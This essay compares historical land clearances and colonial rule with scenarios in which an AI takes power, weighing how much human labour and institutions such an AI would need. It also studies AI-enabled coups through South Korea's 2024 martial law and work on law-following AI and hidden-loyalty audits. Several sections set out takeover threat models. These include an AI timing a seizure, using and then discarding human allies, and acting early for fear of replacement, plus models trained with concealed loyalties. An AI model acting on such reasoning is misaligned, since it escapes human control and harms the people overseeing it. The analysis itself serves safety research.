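Many Highlanders believed in *dùthchas*, the principle that clan members had a permanent right to rent land in the clan's territory. Scottish law had never recognised it. Chiefs had held written titles to the land for generations but had not used them to clear whole valleys, because they wanted the people there. When they no longer wanted the people, they could clear the valleys without a new law or court, because existing law already made them the owners.

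Resistance had some effect. In 1813 the people of Kildonan held off the estate's agents for more than six weeks and won concessions. Sellar's evictions in Strathnaver the next year led a local judge, Robert McKid, to charge him with crimes including culpable homicide, roughly equivalent to manslaughter. A court acquitted Sellar in 1816. The case was about how he had carried out the evictions, not whether the estate had the right to evict.

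The Crofters Holdings Act of 1886 gave crofters secure tenure and a way to get fair rents. Parliament passed it after protests in the Highlands and a reform that had given many crofters the vote. Most of the clearances were long over by then.

Sutherland weakens the idea that people in Tasmania lost their land only because there was no state to inherit. The Highlands had plenty of institutions, and the landlords used them to remove people. They kept the ones that protected ownership and enforced contracts, but dismantled the townships and the tacksmen's leases, which had organised people's work. The Sutherland estate could do without tacksmen because it no longer needed that work, whereas the Spaniards in Peru had needed native lords and labour drafts to get work from the population.

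The outcomes were also very different. Most cleared tenants in Sutherland survived the move, and they remained British subjects with some access to courts and newspapers. A working legal system may have made removal less deadly as well as easier. But disease also caused many of the deaths in Tasmania, and two cases can't show how much difference the law made.

### When an AI would be in the landlord's position

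An AI would resemble the Sutherland estate if it wanted something that people were using and could get more value from it than they could pay. That could be land, though electricity or cooling water may be more likely. People could lose these resources without the AI being hostile to them or taking over. If an AI company could earn more from a unit of power than a household could afford to pay for it, the company would get the power through ordinary markets and contracts. An AI with a valid title might then want to preserve the land registry, the courts and the police, because they would make it easier to remove people. The settlers in Tasmania, by contrast, had to fight for the grassland. They lost more than 200 lives, and the Black Line was a very expensive failure.

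So an AI could inherit human institutions and still leave people worse off than the tribute payers of Peru. Working courts and ministries would be little evidence that people were safe. People's safety would depend more on whether the surviving institutions relied on human work and taxes or only recorded who owned what.

The comparison fails if the AI wants little that people use. A data centre earns far more than a sheep farm from a much smaller site. A modest number of data centres might leave most people where they are, although a rapidly growing machine economy might not. Whether an AI would tolerate people it did not need also depends on its goals, which we can't infer from the economics of sheep farming.

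The settlers and landlords were also less independent than they looked. Tasmania's colonists relied on convict shepherds, British soldiers and ships from home. Highland landlords sold wool and mutton to growing industrial towns, so they needed many people to be working and earning, though not the people in Strathnaver. An AI that still sold most of what it made to human customers could likewise ruin a particular town or occupation without losing much, but it would lose its market if it ruined everyone.

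That wider economy also gave the evicted Highlanders somewhere to go. Some found jobs in Lowland cities, and others took up land in Canada or Australia, which settlers had in some cases taken from its earlier inhabitants. Their labour was worth little to the Duke and Duchess of Sutherland, but a mill owner in Glasgow would pay for it. If machines could do the mill's work equally well, the evicted would have no second employer to turn to.

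## An AI that takes power while it still needs human workers

An AI that took power in 2026 would need people to run its power stations, mine its metals and make its chips, much as the Spaniards in Peru needed native workers to dig silver. It would therefore have a reason to keep the institutions that already organized human labor. The more people it needed, and the longer it needed them, the stronger that reason would be.

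In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, described the point at which AI would no longer need human workers. A self-sufficient AI is a population of AI systems, with its supporting machinery, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. To keep running, the systems would have to maintain the power grid and the buildings that house their chips. To multiply, they would also have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations. They would have to build and repair the robots that did the physical work. More efficient software could fit more copies onto the existing chips for a while, but those gains would eventually run out.

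By this definition, an AI isn't self-sufficient just because it could do all these jobs. If people were still running the power stations when they died, the AI might lose electricity before it could build robots to replace them. Cotra also thinks an AI could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control of it while still relying on people for important physical tasks.

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 conversation with Cotra, the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

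### Hands, repairs and unwritten knowledge

Cotra and Lee disagree more about robots than about how clever AI will become. Cotra suspects that humanoid robots are not yet very useful mainly because their software is poor, as she thinks was true of self-driving cars. Lee thinks their bodies are inadequate too. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. The moderator, Clara Collier, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that today's sensors can't record the signals a robot would need to learn this from. She also gave the usual reply, that robots could combine other kinds of sensor, as self-driving cars use radar and lasers because their cameras see less well than eyes.

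Lee is at least as worried about repair. A human body works for decades and heals when cut. If a motor in a robot's elbow wears out after a week and the robot has to go back to the factory, it won't be worth buying. For most tasks, he expects companies to prefer a simple specialised machine that does 90 percent of the work, with a person to bring it parts and fix it when it breaks. Automation could then go very far and still need some people, for example to climb telephone poles or to be on site when a digger gets stuck at a mine in Chile.

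Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over these leftover jobs. Language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time because companies trained them on a wide range of text, and she thinks robots could learn physical skills in the same way. She also thinks a very intelligent AI might invent tiny self-replicating machines based on biology, and so bypass most of today's factories. Lee doesn't rule that out but thinks it could take decades.

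They also disagree about unwritten knowledge. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left behind the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know which settings keep a particular machine from going wrong. The East India Company had a similar problem in Bengal, where it could not raise a steady revenue without the zamindars who knew the land.

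Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because chip plants can't keep up with demand, and that AI may become good enough at trial and error to rediscover the rest. Companies are already buying footage of people's hands at work because robots can't learn hand movements from the internet, according to *Robotics companies pay people to film themselves doing dishes and chores* (Komando, 2026). This supports Cotra's claim that companies have an incentive to collect such knowledge, but washing dishes is very different from repairing a chip-making machine.

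### What humanoid robots could do in 2026

Output of humanoid robots is growing fast from a low base. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 robots shipped in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, and expects more than 50,000 for the full year. TechNode (2026) gives 19,100 for the half-year and a forecast of 60,000 for the full year.

The two counts differ widely on how the robots are used. Counterpoint Research puts more than 60 percent in entertainment, research and the production of training data, and only 13 percent in manufacturing, which would be about 2,900 robots worldwide. TechNode puts industrial and commercial uses above 70 percent, but "commercial" may include robots rented for shows. An older count, in the Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*, supports the lower estimate of useful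 work. It puts 2025 sales for industrial and professional use at about 7,000 and reports that many of these robots were not doing productive work. By comparison, factories installed about 542,000 ordinary industrial robots in 2024.

The humanoid robots that work in factories are slow. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes a Chinese maker of wheel bearings whose robots load parts with a success rate above 98 percent. The robots take 35 to 40 seconds per load, while a skilled worker takes about 15. A robot therefore makes nearly 100 attempts an hour, and at a 98 percent success rate somebody has to deal with about two failures an hour. The robots needed about 15,000 practice grasps before they could hold the parts steadily. Robots are at least eight years away from doing more skilled jobs in car production, such as welding and wiring, according to the same report.

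At BMW's plant in South Carolina, a humanoid robot called Figure 02 loaded 90,000 sheet-metal parts over 11 months, or about one every 50 seconds of running time. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*, a Czech report on car factories, notes that the robot performed the same operation throughout. A different part or an unexpected position can make such robots slow down or stop. Jacobs reports in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans* that UBTech, a leading Chinese manufacturer, said its robots were 30 to 50 percent as productive as a human worker and aimed for 80 percent by 2027. A person still had to change the robots' hands between tasks.

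Small failures are expensive on a production line. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* calculates that a factory with 99 percent reliability loses about five hours a month, and that stopping a line can cost tens of thousands of dollars a minute. At $10,000 a minute, five hours cost $3 million. Specialised machines are also still faster than humanoids, as Lee expects. The Robot Report gives about 1,000 parcels an hour for the best humanoid demonstrations and 1,300 to nearly 3,000 for dedicated sorting robots.

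Still, the growth rate makes Cotra's forecast less strange than these results suggest. If humanoid output doubled every year from 50,000 in 2026, it would pass 50 million a year in 2036. Published forecasts imply only slightly slower growth. TechNode's projection of 500,000 in 2030 implies about 70 percent a year, and a Bank of America estimate of 1.2 million implies about 90 percent. But the number of robots at work depends as much on how long they last as on output. If they wear out after one year, that number can never exceed one year's production.

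Even without a takeover, companies are also reducing their need for workers. Vedomosti's *Андроиды выходят на смену* (2026), a survey of humanoids in industry, reports that Samsung wants to fully or almost fully automate its factories worldwide by 2030, with AI agents supervising the lines. BMW has already given Figure 02's successor a less predictable job, sorting mixed parts from large containers. An AI that seized power in 2032 might therefore need far fewer people than one that did so in 2026.

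### AI agents that already employ people

AI agents have begun to hire people for work they can't do themselves. Andon Labs, a startup in San Francisco, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company credit card and a shop, and told it to make a profit. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company had signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. Luna chose the stock, set the prices, advertised jobs on Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone. It offered some of them work after one call of 5 to 15 minutes, and did not always mention that it was an AI.

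In August 2026, one of Luna's workers became the first to be fired on its recommendation, after being late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026), Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Staff at Andon Labs told it to look up the policy and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the lab reviewed the decision and carried it out. Newer models are more capable than the one Luna runs on, so the lapse is weak evidence about an AI capable of taking over a country.

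The legal arrangements are more relevant. Andon Labs is the formal employer and guarantees the workers' pay. Luna could manage people because a company with a bank account and a lease backed it, and because job sites and employment contracts already existed. Once, while Luna was offline, two customers came in and the employee on duty couldn't take their money because nobody had authorised it. Fortune (2026) describes a café where the lead agent advertised for a barista, screened and interviewed applicants, and made offers, while people again did the physical work.

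On the website RentAHuman, AI agents can hire people for errands, deliveries and inspections. Financial Express' *Beyond the bot* reported that more than 160,000 people had signed up while only 81 agents were posting jobs. RentAHuman now advertises more than 787,000 profiles. But most of the employers appear to be human. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 paid tasks listed on 31 May 2026, all but one of them on RentAHuman. Accounts labelled as human had posted 676, and accounts labelled as agents or bots had posted 72. Almost half of the 779 tasks required physical action, and more than half had already been cancelled.

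Of the agents' listings, 75 percent required physical action, proof of location or repeated checks, compared with 55 percent of those from human posters. But all the agent listings came from only 20 account names, and the labels may be wrong, so YeckehZaare treats the difference as something to test further. The website does show that many people will offer to work for an AI if it pays them, and that the AI can find them through an ordinary marketplace.

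### Fifty million workers, one million or one thousand

Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems, and Lee agreed, though neither had counted. Cotra wants somebody to map the whole supply chain, work out how many people could disappear without affecting the AI, and track the number still needed as it falls. She thinks the risk is very different if the AI needs a thousand people rather than a million, because a workforce that small could consist of people it had coerced or who had willingly joined it.

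The number of workers the AI needs also affects how much of a state it would have reason to keep. Workers need food, medical care and housing. Suppose, for illustration, that each worker in the AI's supply chain needs one other worker to provide these things, and that every worker has one dependant, so each supply-chain job requires four people. An AI that needed 50 million supply-chain workers would then have to keep 200 million people alive and reasonably healthy. With one million workers the total would be 4 million, and with one thousand it would be 4,000.

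| | 50 million workers | One million workers | One thousand workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency | National currencies that shops and suppliers already accept | One currency, or company credit that local shops accept | None, since the AI could hand out goods |
| Payroll | Thousands of separate employers | One very large company | A list of names |
| Food supply | Farms, traders and shops in many countries | Contracts with farms in a few regions | Warehouses or a few automated farms |
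| Police | National and local forces | Forces in the mining and factory districts | Some guards and cameras |
| Courts | Criminal courts, and commercial courts for disputes between firms | Local courts or company tribunals | The AI's own rulings |

If the AI needed 50 million workers, it would have a strong reason to inherit whole states. Firms need to trust that customers will pay, workers need wages they can spend, and somebody has to stop people from stealing copper cable. Governments already meet these needs, and replacing them could interrupt the supply of chips and power. The AI could give orders to ministers and company directors, as the Spaniards did to native lords, and leave most people's daily lives alone.

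A single company could employ one million workers, since a few already employ more. But those companies rely on governments for roads, schools and courts. The AI would need either a friendly government where its workers lived or a very large company town. It would have little reason to care about institutions elsewhere, such as a tax office on another continent.

If the AI needed only one thousand workers, there would be almost no institutions for it to inherit. Four thousand people could live for years on stored food and medicine, and the AI would know each of them. It might keep a few police officers or doctors, but it wouldn't need a police force or a health ministry.

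The largest of these numbers, 200 million, is only about 2.5 percent of the world's population. An AI with 50 million workers might therefore have good reasons to preserve government in Taiwan but not in a country outside its supply chain.

Two things could make the AI keep more human institutions than this arithmetic suggests. Lee points out that the essential jobs are scattered. If a thousand workers are spread over 200 mines, ports and repair depots, five at each, they can't all live off one warehouse, and the AI may have to keep some local society going around each site. The AI may also be unsure whom it needs. Collier observes that it is hard to separate the chips and energy that support AI from the rest of the economy, and Cotra expects a period when nobody can tell how replaceable the remaining workers are. A cautious AI would avoid breaking up institutions until it knew which workers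 it needed.

The Spaniards in Peru were short of both administrators and labourers, and relied on native lords to make up for both. An AI would be short only of labourers, because it could run a copy of itself in every tax office and personnel department, and it might be a better administrator than the native lords were. So it could inherit a ministry's records and legal powers while dismissing most of its office staff. It would want to keep the people who do physical work and those whose orders the workers will follow.

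### Why an AI might not wait

It seems foolish for an AI to take power while it still needs people if it will soon be able to manage without them. In Patel's interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, treats waiting as the central case. Misaligned systems could behave well while companies and governments built automated factories and armies for them, then stop taking orders. An AI that succeeded might never rule through human institutions as the Spanish did, because it would already have its own workforce when it took over.

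Competition between AIs is the main reason to expect one to take power while it still needs human workers. Suppose several AIs have different goals and each is trying to end up in charge. The first to seize important data centres would gain an advantage over the others, but it might also start a conflict with humanity before it was strong enough to win. An AI that waited would grow stronger, but another might act first. Shulman adds that an AI may also act early because it expects its developer to replace it with a newer model or fears that somebody will discover its plans.

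A hypothetical example shows how human allies can affect when an AI tries to take power. Suppose an AI has a 40 percent chance of winning if it acts now. In a year it would have an 80 percent chance, but there is a 30 percent risk that a rival will have shut it out by then. Waiting gives it a 56 percent chance overall (0.7 × 0.8), so it waits. If an alliance with a government would raise its present chance to 60 percent but make no difference a year later, it does better to act now. An AI racing a rival therefore has more use for human allies than one with no rivals, and is also more likely to take power before it has enough robots.

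The argument assumes that the AIs can't agree to wait and share the result. If they could make binding agreements, or if most of them were copies of one model with the same goals, there would be no race. But a race might help workers afterward. Several AIs that each needed electricians might have to compete for them, and an electrician could then have a second employer to turn to, as the evicted Highlanders did.

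Shulman uses the conquest of Mexico to explain how such alliances might end. Most of the people who overthrew the Aztecs were locals who wanted to be rid of them, and the Spaniards gradually subjugated these allies as well. Human factions pursuing their own interests might similarly do much of the work of putting humanity under an AI's control. His summary is fair about who ended up ruling Mexico, but conquerors did not treat all their local allies alike. The people of Tlaxcala won lasting privileges, while in Bengal the East India Company replaced its ally Mir Jafar after three years.

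A government that helped an AI win would presumably keep its army, treasury and courts at first, since these would make it a useful ally. The protection they gave the government would weaken as the AI grew stronger. Shulman argues that an AI able to improve its allies' weapons would need fewer allies. Better weapons would not reduce its need for miners or electricians, however. An AI could therefore stop needing a friendly government's soldiers while it still relied on that country's power engineers, and it might then remove the government and keep the electricity company. Something similar happened in Mexico, where the Crown dispensed with the encomenderos and went on collecting the tribute.

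### Whether people would work for it

Lee accepts that an AI could in theory run a society through people wearing cameras and earpieces that told them exactly what to do. He thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do. But he doesn't think people would put up with it, and he hopes they wouldn't. He also rejects Cotra's suggestion that a thousand unskilled workers might be enough, and says the number is probably in the tens of millions.

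His doubt about obedience is strongest for the arrangement he describes. Workers who know that an AI has overthrown their government and still depends on them have a motive to refuse to work and the power to harm it by refusing. If Lee is right about unwritten knowledge, a few thousand chip engineers could do it serious harm by staying at home. The AI could threaten them, but it would have trouble telling whether a frightened engineer who failed to fix a machine had really tried.

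An AI that inherited existing institutions would avoid much of this trouble. Most people would go to the same job, under the same manager, for wages in the same currency. Some would not know that an AI was in charge, and others would know but keep working because they needed the money. Workers already accept some of what Lee describes. Vedomosti reported that robot dogs at a Hyundai plant in Singapore followed workers and recorded them, while an AI compared the recordings with a standard and raised an alarm when someone made a mistake. But those workers had an ordinary employer and could leave, so their consent is poor evidence that people would accept the same treatment from a conqueror.

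In Peru, the draft for distant mines drove more men to run away than the old dues did, which suggests where the limit might be. An AI that needed a power station kept running could probably rely on the people who already ran it. If it needed millions of people to move across the world and build robot factories, Lee's doubt would be much more convincing.

### A conqueror with two years to go

On labour, this scenario fits the colonial pattern well. The AI needs work that only people can do, existing institutions already organise that work, and the AI risks losing it if it breaks them. It would also be vulnerable to anyone who controlled supplies or legal titles it needed, as Gonzalo Pizarro was. But an AI might need human labour only briefly, whereas the Spaniards needed native labour for centuries.

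In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra says that in the early 2030s AI will probably outperform the best human experts at all work done on a computer. She thinks such systems could use human labour to build robots, and within perhaps one or two years have enough robots to make chips, gather raw materials and make repairs. If Lee is right about robots, the same process would take decades.

That difference matters because institutions are slow to reorganise. Toledo rebuilt the Inca labour draft about four decades after Pizarro arrived, and the Company took 28 years to settle Bengal's land revenue. An AI might work much faster, but the people it was reorganising would not. If it needed human workers for only two more years, it would probably leave most institutions as they were and redirect what they produced.

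An AI that expected to replace its workers in two years would also have little reason to look after them, like an encomendero whose grant was about to expire. It would want payrolls, food deliveries and policing to continue, since a failure in any of them could stop production within weeks. Schools, pension funds and medical training would bring it almost nothing in that time, so it could let them decay or use their money and electricity to build robots. If it expected to need people for another 30 years, it would have reason to keep the schools open, because it would need to train the children who would replace today's engineers.

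## A small group that seizes a state with AI

An AI that still needed human workers would have good reason to inherit a ministry or a tax office, but it would also have to get the officials to obey. Native lords in Peru kept raising labour after the Spaniards began giving the orders. People who write modern constitutions try to prevent officials from obeying whoever seizes power in this way.

No AI has tried to take over a state, but many people have, often from inside it. They attempt capture, which means gaining control of an institution from inside or above so that it serves the captor while keeping its outward form. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group seizes a state by using AI in place of the people whose cooperation it would otherwise need.

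### The people a coup needs

Constitutional safeguards mostly work by requiring several bodies to agree. A president may command the army while parliament controls its budget. Judges can annul a government's orders and are hard for the government to dismiss. Leaders must face election by a set date, auditors check accounts that other people drew up, and many states split military command so that no single officer controls all the troops near the capital.

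The Mughals' division of offices in Bengal failed once nobody outside the province could keep the two offices separate, and a written rule likewise fails if nobody enforces it. If a president illegally orders soldiers into parliament, the order fails only if a general doesn't pass it on, a pilot doesn't take off or a soldier refuses to go in. The law gives each of them a reason to refuse and a reason to expect that others will. That expectation matters because an officer who thinks a coup will succeed has an incentive to join it early. Kokotajlo similarly described conquest as a contest over whom people expect everyone else to obey.

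Suppose, with invented numbers, that an illegal order needs 20 people, any of whom can stop it, and that each has a 95 percent chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36 percent. If machines that always obey replace 15 of them, the chance rises to $0.95^{5}$, or about 77 percent. Real officers watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent, but a plotter still gains from needing fewer of them.

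### Six hours of martial law

At 22:27 on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea went on television and declared martial law, the country's first since 1980. The opposition held a majority in the National Assembly and had been cutting his budget and impeaching his officials. A martial law decree banned political activity, including the Assembly's. But the constitution requires a president to lift martial law when a majority of the Assembly demands it (Fortune, 2024), so the outcome depended on whether 151 of the 300 members could get into the chamber and vote.

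Police blocked the entrances to the Assembly, so some members climbed the walls, and others never got in. Special forces were coming by helicopter and needed permission to cross Seoul's airspace. The legal scholar Won (2025) recounts in *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* that Colonel Kim Moon-sang refused permission three times, first at 22:46, because nobody would clearly tell him the flight's purpose. His refusals delayed the helicopters by about 40 minutes, and they reached the Assembly at around 23:40.

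Soldiers broke windows to enter the main building. At 01:02, with 190 members present, the Assembly voted unanimously to end martial law. The troops withdrew soon afterward, and Yoon lifted the decree at 04:30, about six hours after he announced it.

Other troops went to the National Election Commission because Yoon suspected election fraud. They took the phones of staff on duty and recorded the computer systems. Their superiors had also wanted to seize the servers, but the legal director of the Defence Counterintelligence Command and all six of her colleagues objected that this would be illegal. Won also credits a legal officer in the Army's 1st Corps, who advised that the declaration was unconstitutional. That corps sent no troops, although others did.

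### Safeguards that failed before the vote

The law required Yoon to consult his cabinet before declaring martial law. According to The Korea Herald's *Yoon Suk Yeol's sentence rises to 7 years in prison on appeal*, he told six ministers of his plan, then summoned six more to make up the required number. He started the meeting when four of the second six had arrived, and he never notified another seven ministers. The Constitutional Court found that the ministers had no real chance to give an opinion and that Yoon declared martial law without their countersignatures (translated in Korea Pro's *Full text*, 2025).

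Split command was no more effective at stopping the operation. The Korea Times' *Special counsel indicts ex-JCS chief over martial law involvement* (2026) reports testimony about Kim Myung-soo, who headed the Joint Chiefs of Staff and was then the country's highest-ranking officer. According to the testimony, legal experts told him he would keep authority over the military under martial law, and aides urged him to have the troops at the Assembly pulled back. Prosecutors accuse him of doing nothing. His side says the defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, had taken over the troops and shut him out. On either account, nobody used the line of command through the Joint Chiefs to stop the operation.

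Yoon had also been able to choose the people in the first line. Three months before the declaration, he had moved a defence minister who opposed the idea of martial law to another post and replaced him with Kim Yong-hyun. At Kim's confirmation hearing, opposition members asked whether he would support martial law. He answered, "Do you think the military would even follow the order?"

Martial law also requires a war or comparable emergency, but a president who commands the armed forces may be able to provoke one. On 4 December 2026 the Seoul High Court sentenced Yoon to 23 years, down from 30, over drone flights into North Korea meant to create a pretext for martial law, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026).

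### What the soldiers did

The vote was the formal safeguard that worked that night. The Constitutional Court found that Yoon had told commanders to "break down the doors and drag out the people inside" before enough members arrived. It concluded that the Assembly could act so quickly only because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their duties passively.

It is harder to say which individuals deserve the credit. NPR's *After trying to impose martial law, South Korea's president faces an impeachment* (2024) reports that Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the special forces, said he received the order to drag lawmakers out and did not relay it. But in September 2026 a Seoul court sentenced him to nine years in prison. It found that he had played the leading part in sending special forces into the Assembly to stop the vote, though it counted his later cooperation with investigators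 in his favour (Choi 2026, *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형*, in Korean).

Colonel Cho Sung-hyun's reputation changed even more. He became famous for telling reinforcements not to cross a bridge to the island where the Assembly stands, and he received a medal for it in September 2025. In August 2026 a second team of prosecutors charged him with taking part in the insurrection. According to their timeline, reported by the Seoul newspaper *Kyunghyang Shinmun*, Cho told the officer leading the reinforcements at about 01:04, two minutes after the vote, that everyone inside had to be dragged out. About 20 minutes later he said the situation was strange and told the officer to wait. The first team had given more weight to the instruction to wait and declined to charge Cho.

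The same prosecutors indicted Hong Jang-won, a deputy head of the intelligence service who had testified that he ignored Yoon's order to help with arrests. They say he told his staff to set up contacts with the counterintelligence command and the police (Choi, 2026, *홍장원·조성현도 내란 가담*). Neither man's trial is over. Officers in their position have an obvious reason to claim they were reluctant even if they obeyed, so the best evidence of reluctance is that two courts independently found it among the soldiers and police as a whole.

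If the prosecutors are right about Cho, individual conscience mattered less than the early accounts suggested, and the vote mattered more. Before 01:02, an officer who refused to move was disobeying his commander in chief. Afterward he could point to a constitutional decision and guess that other officers would do the same. Everyone learned from the vote, at the same time, which side was likely to win. But the members needed time to hold it, and Kim Moon-sang's refusals gave them some of that time.

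Fear of punishment may also have mattered. Semafor's *South Korea’s military resisted martial law attempt* (2024) quotes a lawmaker who said the troops were "soft-pedaling" their orders, perhaps because participants in earlier coups had faced prosecution. The Diplomat (2025) also criticises the operation's poor coordination, and a better-prepared president might have had soldiers in the chamber before any lawmaker arrived. The attempt is therefore good evidence of how a coup can fail, but much weaker evidence that a modern democracy would defeat a competent one.

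### Courts two years later

The Constitutional Court removed Yoon on 4 April 2025, four months after he declared martial law. A district court sentenced him to life in prison in February 2026 for leading an insurrection, and an appeals court will rule on 26 January 2027. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Two years after martial law, 75 have been indicted* counts 56 people facing insurrection charges, 15 of whom were acquitted in their first trials. In November 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the declaration was "inherently unconstitutional and unlawful", but it narrowed the crime by requiring prosecutors to show that a defendant was at least willing to accept the overthrow of the constitutional order.

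These rulings could not have freed the Assembly that night, but they may deter the next attempt. They worked because officials still carried out court orders. Carrying them out took effort, since Yoon used his security guards to block his arrest in January 2025. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence for obstructing his arrest and related offences (Kapoor, 2026, *South Korea top court upholds Yoon's 7-year sentence*).

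### Doing without the colonels

In April 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research group Forethought. They argue that advanced AI could let a handful of people, or even one, take over an established democracy. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview about the report, Davidson starts with coups without AI because the new danger comes from the parts of that process AI would remove.

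A head of state or a general could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to him alone. He could buy them without planning a coup, because automation saves money, rival armies are doing it, and a system that obeys the chain of command seems like a sensible purchase. But if every system in the chain obeys the one above it, all of them obey whoever is at the top. An AI air controller that obeyed the chain of command would have cleared the helicopters at 22:46 because a superior requested it.

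The head of an AI company, or a few of its engineers, could instead train a model with a hidden loyalty to themselves. It would behave normally for the government agencies that bought it but serve its makers when they called on it. Officials at those agencies couldn't refuse to take part, because they wouldn't know about the loyalty. Robert Clive needed a separate secret agreement with each general he wanted to turn, whereas one model with a hidden loyalty could serve its makers in ten agencies. If companies also used that model to train its successors, it might pass the loyalty on.

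Exclusive access to very strong AI would help a small group seize a state even if no government office had been automated. Plotters usually need planners, weapons engineers, computer experts and people who can win over the public, and any of these recruits may demand a share of power or report the plot. If the group had the only AI systems that could do this work better than people, it would have the equivalent of a large expert staff without those risks, and its opponents would have nothing comparable. This advantage would shrink if several companies and public bodies had systems of similar strength.

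There is good reason to doubt that anyone could replace an army with AI soon. Humanoid robots in factories still work at about half a person's speed, and soldiers will probably be doing the guarding and arresting for some years. But several of the people who slowed the operation in Seoul had desk jobs. They cleared flights, gave legal advice and passed on orders, and AI could take over much of that work long before it could physically remove lawmakers from a parliament. If it did, the soldiers sent to the parliament would be nearly the only people left who could refuse.

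Copies of a single model would also tend to make the same choice, unlike a group of officers. In the earlier example, 20 people who each had a 95 percent chance of obeying would all obey only about a third of the time. With 20 copies of a model that had the same chance of obeying, the plot would have nearly a 95 percent chance of getting past all of them. If the developer had trained the model well enough to refuse, the plot would almost always fail. The outcome would therefore depend mostly on how one company trained its model, instead of on the decisions of 20 people.

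### Machines that refuse

Davidson and his co-authors want developers to use that power to prevent coups by building models that follow the law and refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, including the company's own chief executive or a head of state. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues make a broader case for AI that obeys the law. They worry about "AI henchmen", systems as loyal as a criminal's accomplice but with no fear of prison. Governments have relied on the chance that an accomplice will refuse or confess. If AI does the accomplice's work, its designers have to build in a reason to refuse.

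The martial law case in Seoul shows how difficult the design would be. An AI that had to decide at 22:46 whether martial law was legal would have needed an answer that the Supreme Court gave almost two years later. Judges even disagreed about whether Yoon's press aides had to follow his instructions. The first court held that doing so was their job, even when the instructions rested on false information, and acquitted Yoon on that charge. The appeals court overruled it in April 2026 and held that officials need not follow unlawful instructions.

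Kim Moon-sang's conduct suggests a more modest rule. He asked what the flight was for and refused it while he had no clear answer, without settling the constitutional question. An AI could likewise pause an unusual order to use force at home and ask a second authority, such as a court or the speaker of parliament, to confirm it. But if North Korean commandos had really been attacking Seoul, a 40-minute delay could have been disastrous. The rule would therefore need an exception for real emergencies, although Yoon also claimed there was an emergency.

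Following the law would also do little against a ruler who controlled the legislature and could change the law first. Nor would it have helped the tenants of the Sutherland estate, whose landlords evicted them under valid titles. The proposal is mainly a defence against illegal seizures, though it would force a would-be ruler to use public procedures that take time and give opponents a chance to organise.

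Another objection is that letting a developer decide which orders a military AI refuses gives a private company a veto over an elected government. In *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, Mei and Broyde (2025) argue that a state may use AI to exercise public power only if representative institutions have authorised it, and that local bodies should be able to reject it. They discuss welfare and housing systems that governments already automate, but their argument also applies to military AI, where it implies that a legislature should write the rules on refusing orders. That seems better than leaving them to the developer, as long as the legislature writes them before a president like Yoon takes office.

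The report's second group of proposals would divide control. No executive should be able to change what a company's models do alone, and a government should buy the AI for critical systems from several independent developers. A plotter who had to corrupt all three of a government's suppliers, with a one-in-ten chance at each, would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding if the suppliers were independent. They may not be, because companies copy one another's methods and hire one another's staff. Sharing the strongest systems more widely also gives thieves and foreign spies more targets. Davidson and his co-authors accept some of that risk because they think a monopoly is more dangerous.

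Finally, they want transparency about what the strongest systems can do, what rules they follow and who is using them, along with outside audits for hidden loyalties. There is some evidence that such audits can work. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed, so auditors probably need much more access than an ordinary customer gets. The evidence is limited, because the people who hid the goal were not trying to take over a country and the teams knew there was something to find.

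### Rules in force by late 2026

In July 2025, South Korea barred soldiers and police from entering the National Assembly without the Speaker's approval (International IDEA, *Republic of Korea*, 2025). The law makes an illegal order easier to recognise, but someone must still refuse to carry it out.

Under South Korea's present constitution, martial law continues until parliament votes against it, so a president gains by keeping lawmakers out. A proposed amendment would have ended martial law automatically if parliament did not approve it within 48 hours, according to The Standard's *South Korea parliament drops constitutional amendment vote tied to martial law*. Keeping lawmakers out would then have ended martial law instead of prolonging it. The amendment needed 191 votes, but Yoon's former party boycotted the session, and parliament dropped the bill in May 2026. Hwang's *Can South Korean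 soldiers refuse unlawful orders?* (2026) reports that, as of June, the defence ministry was still considering whether soldiers should have a formal right to refuse orders of doubtful legality.

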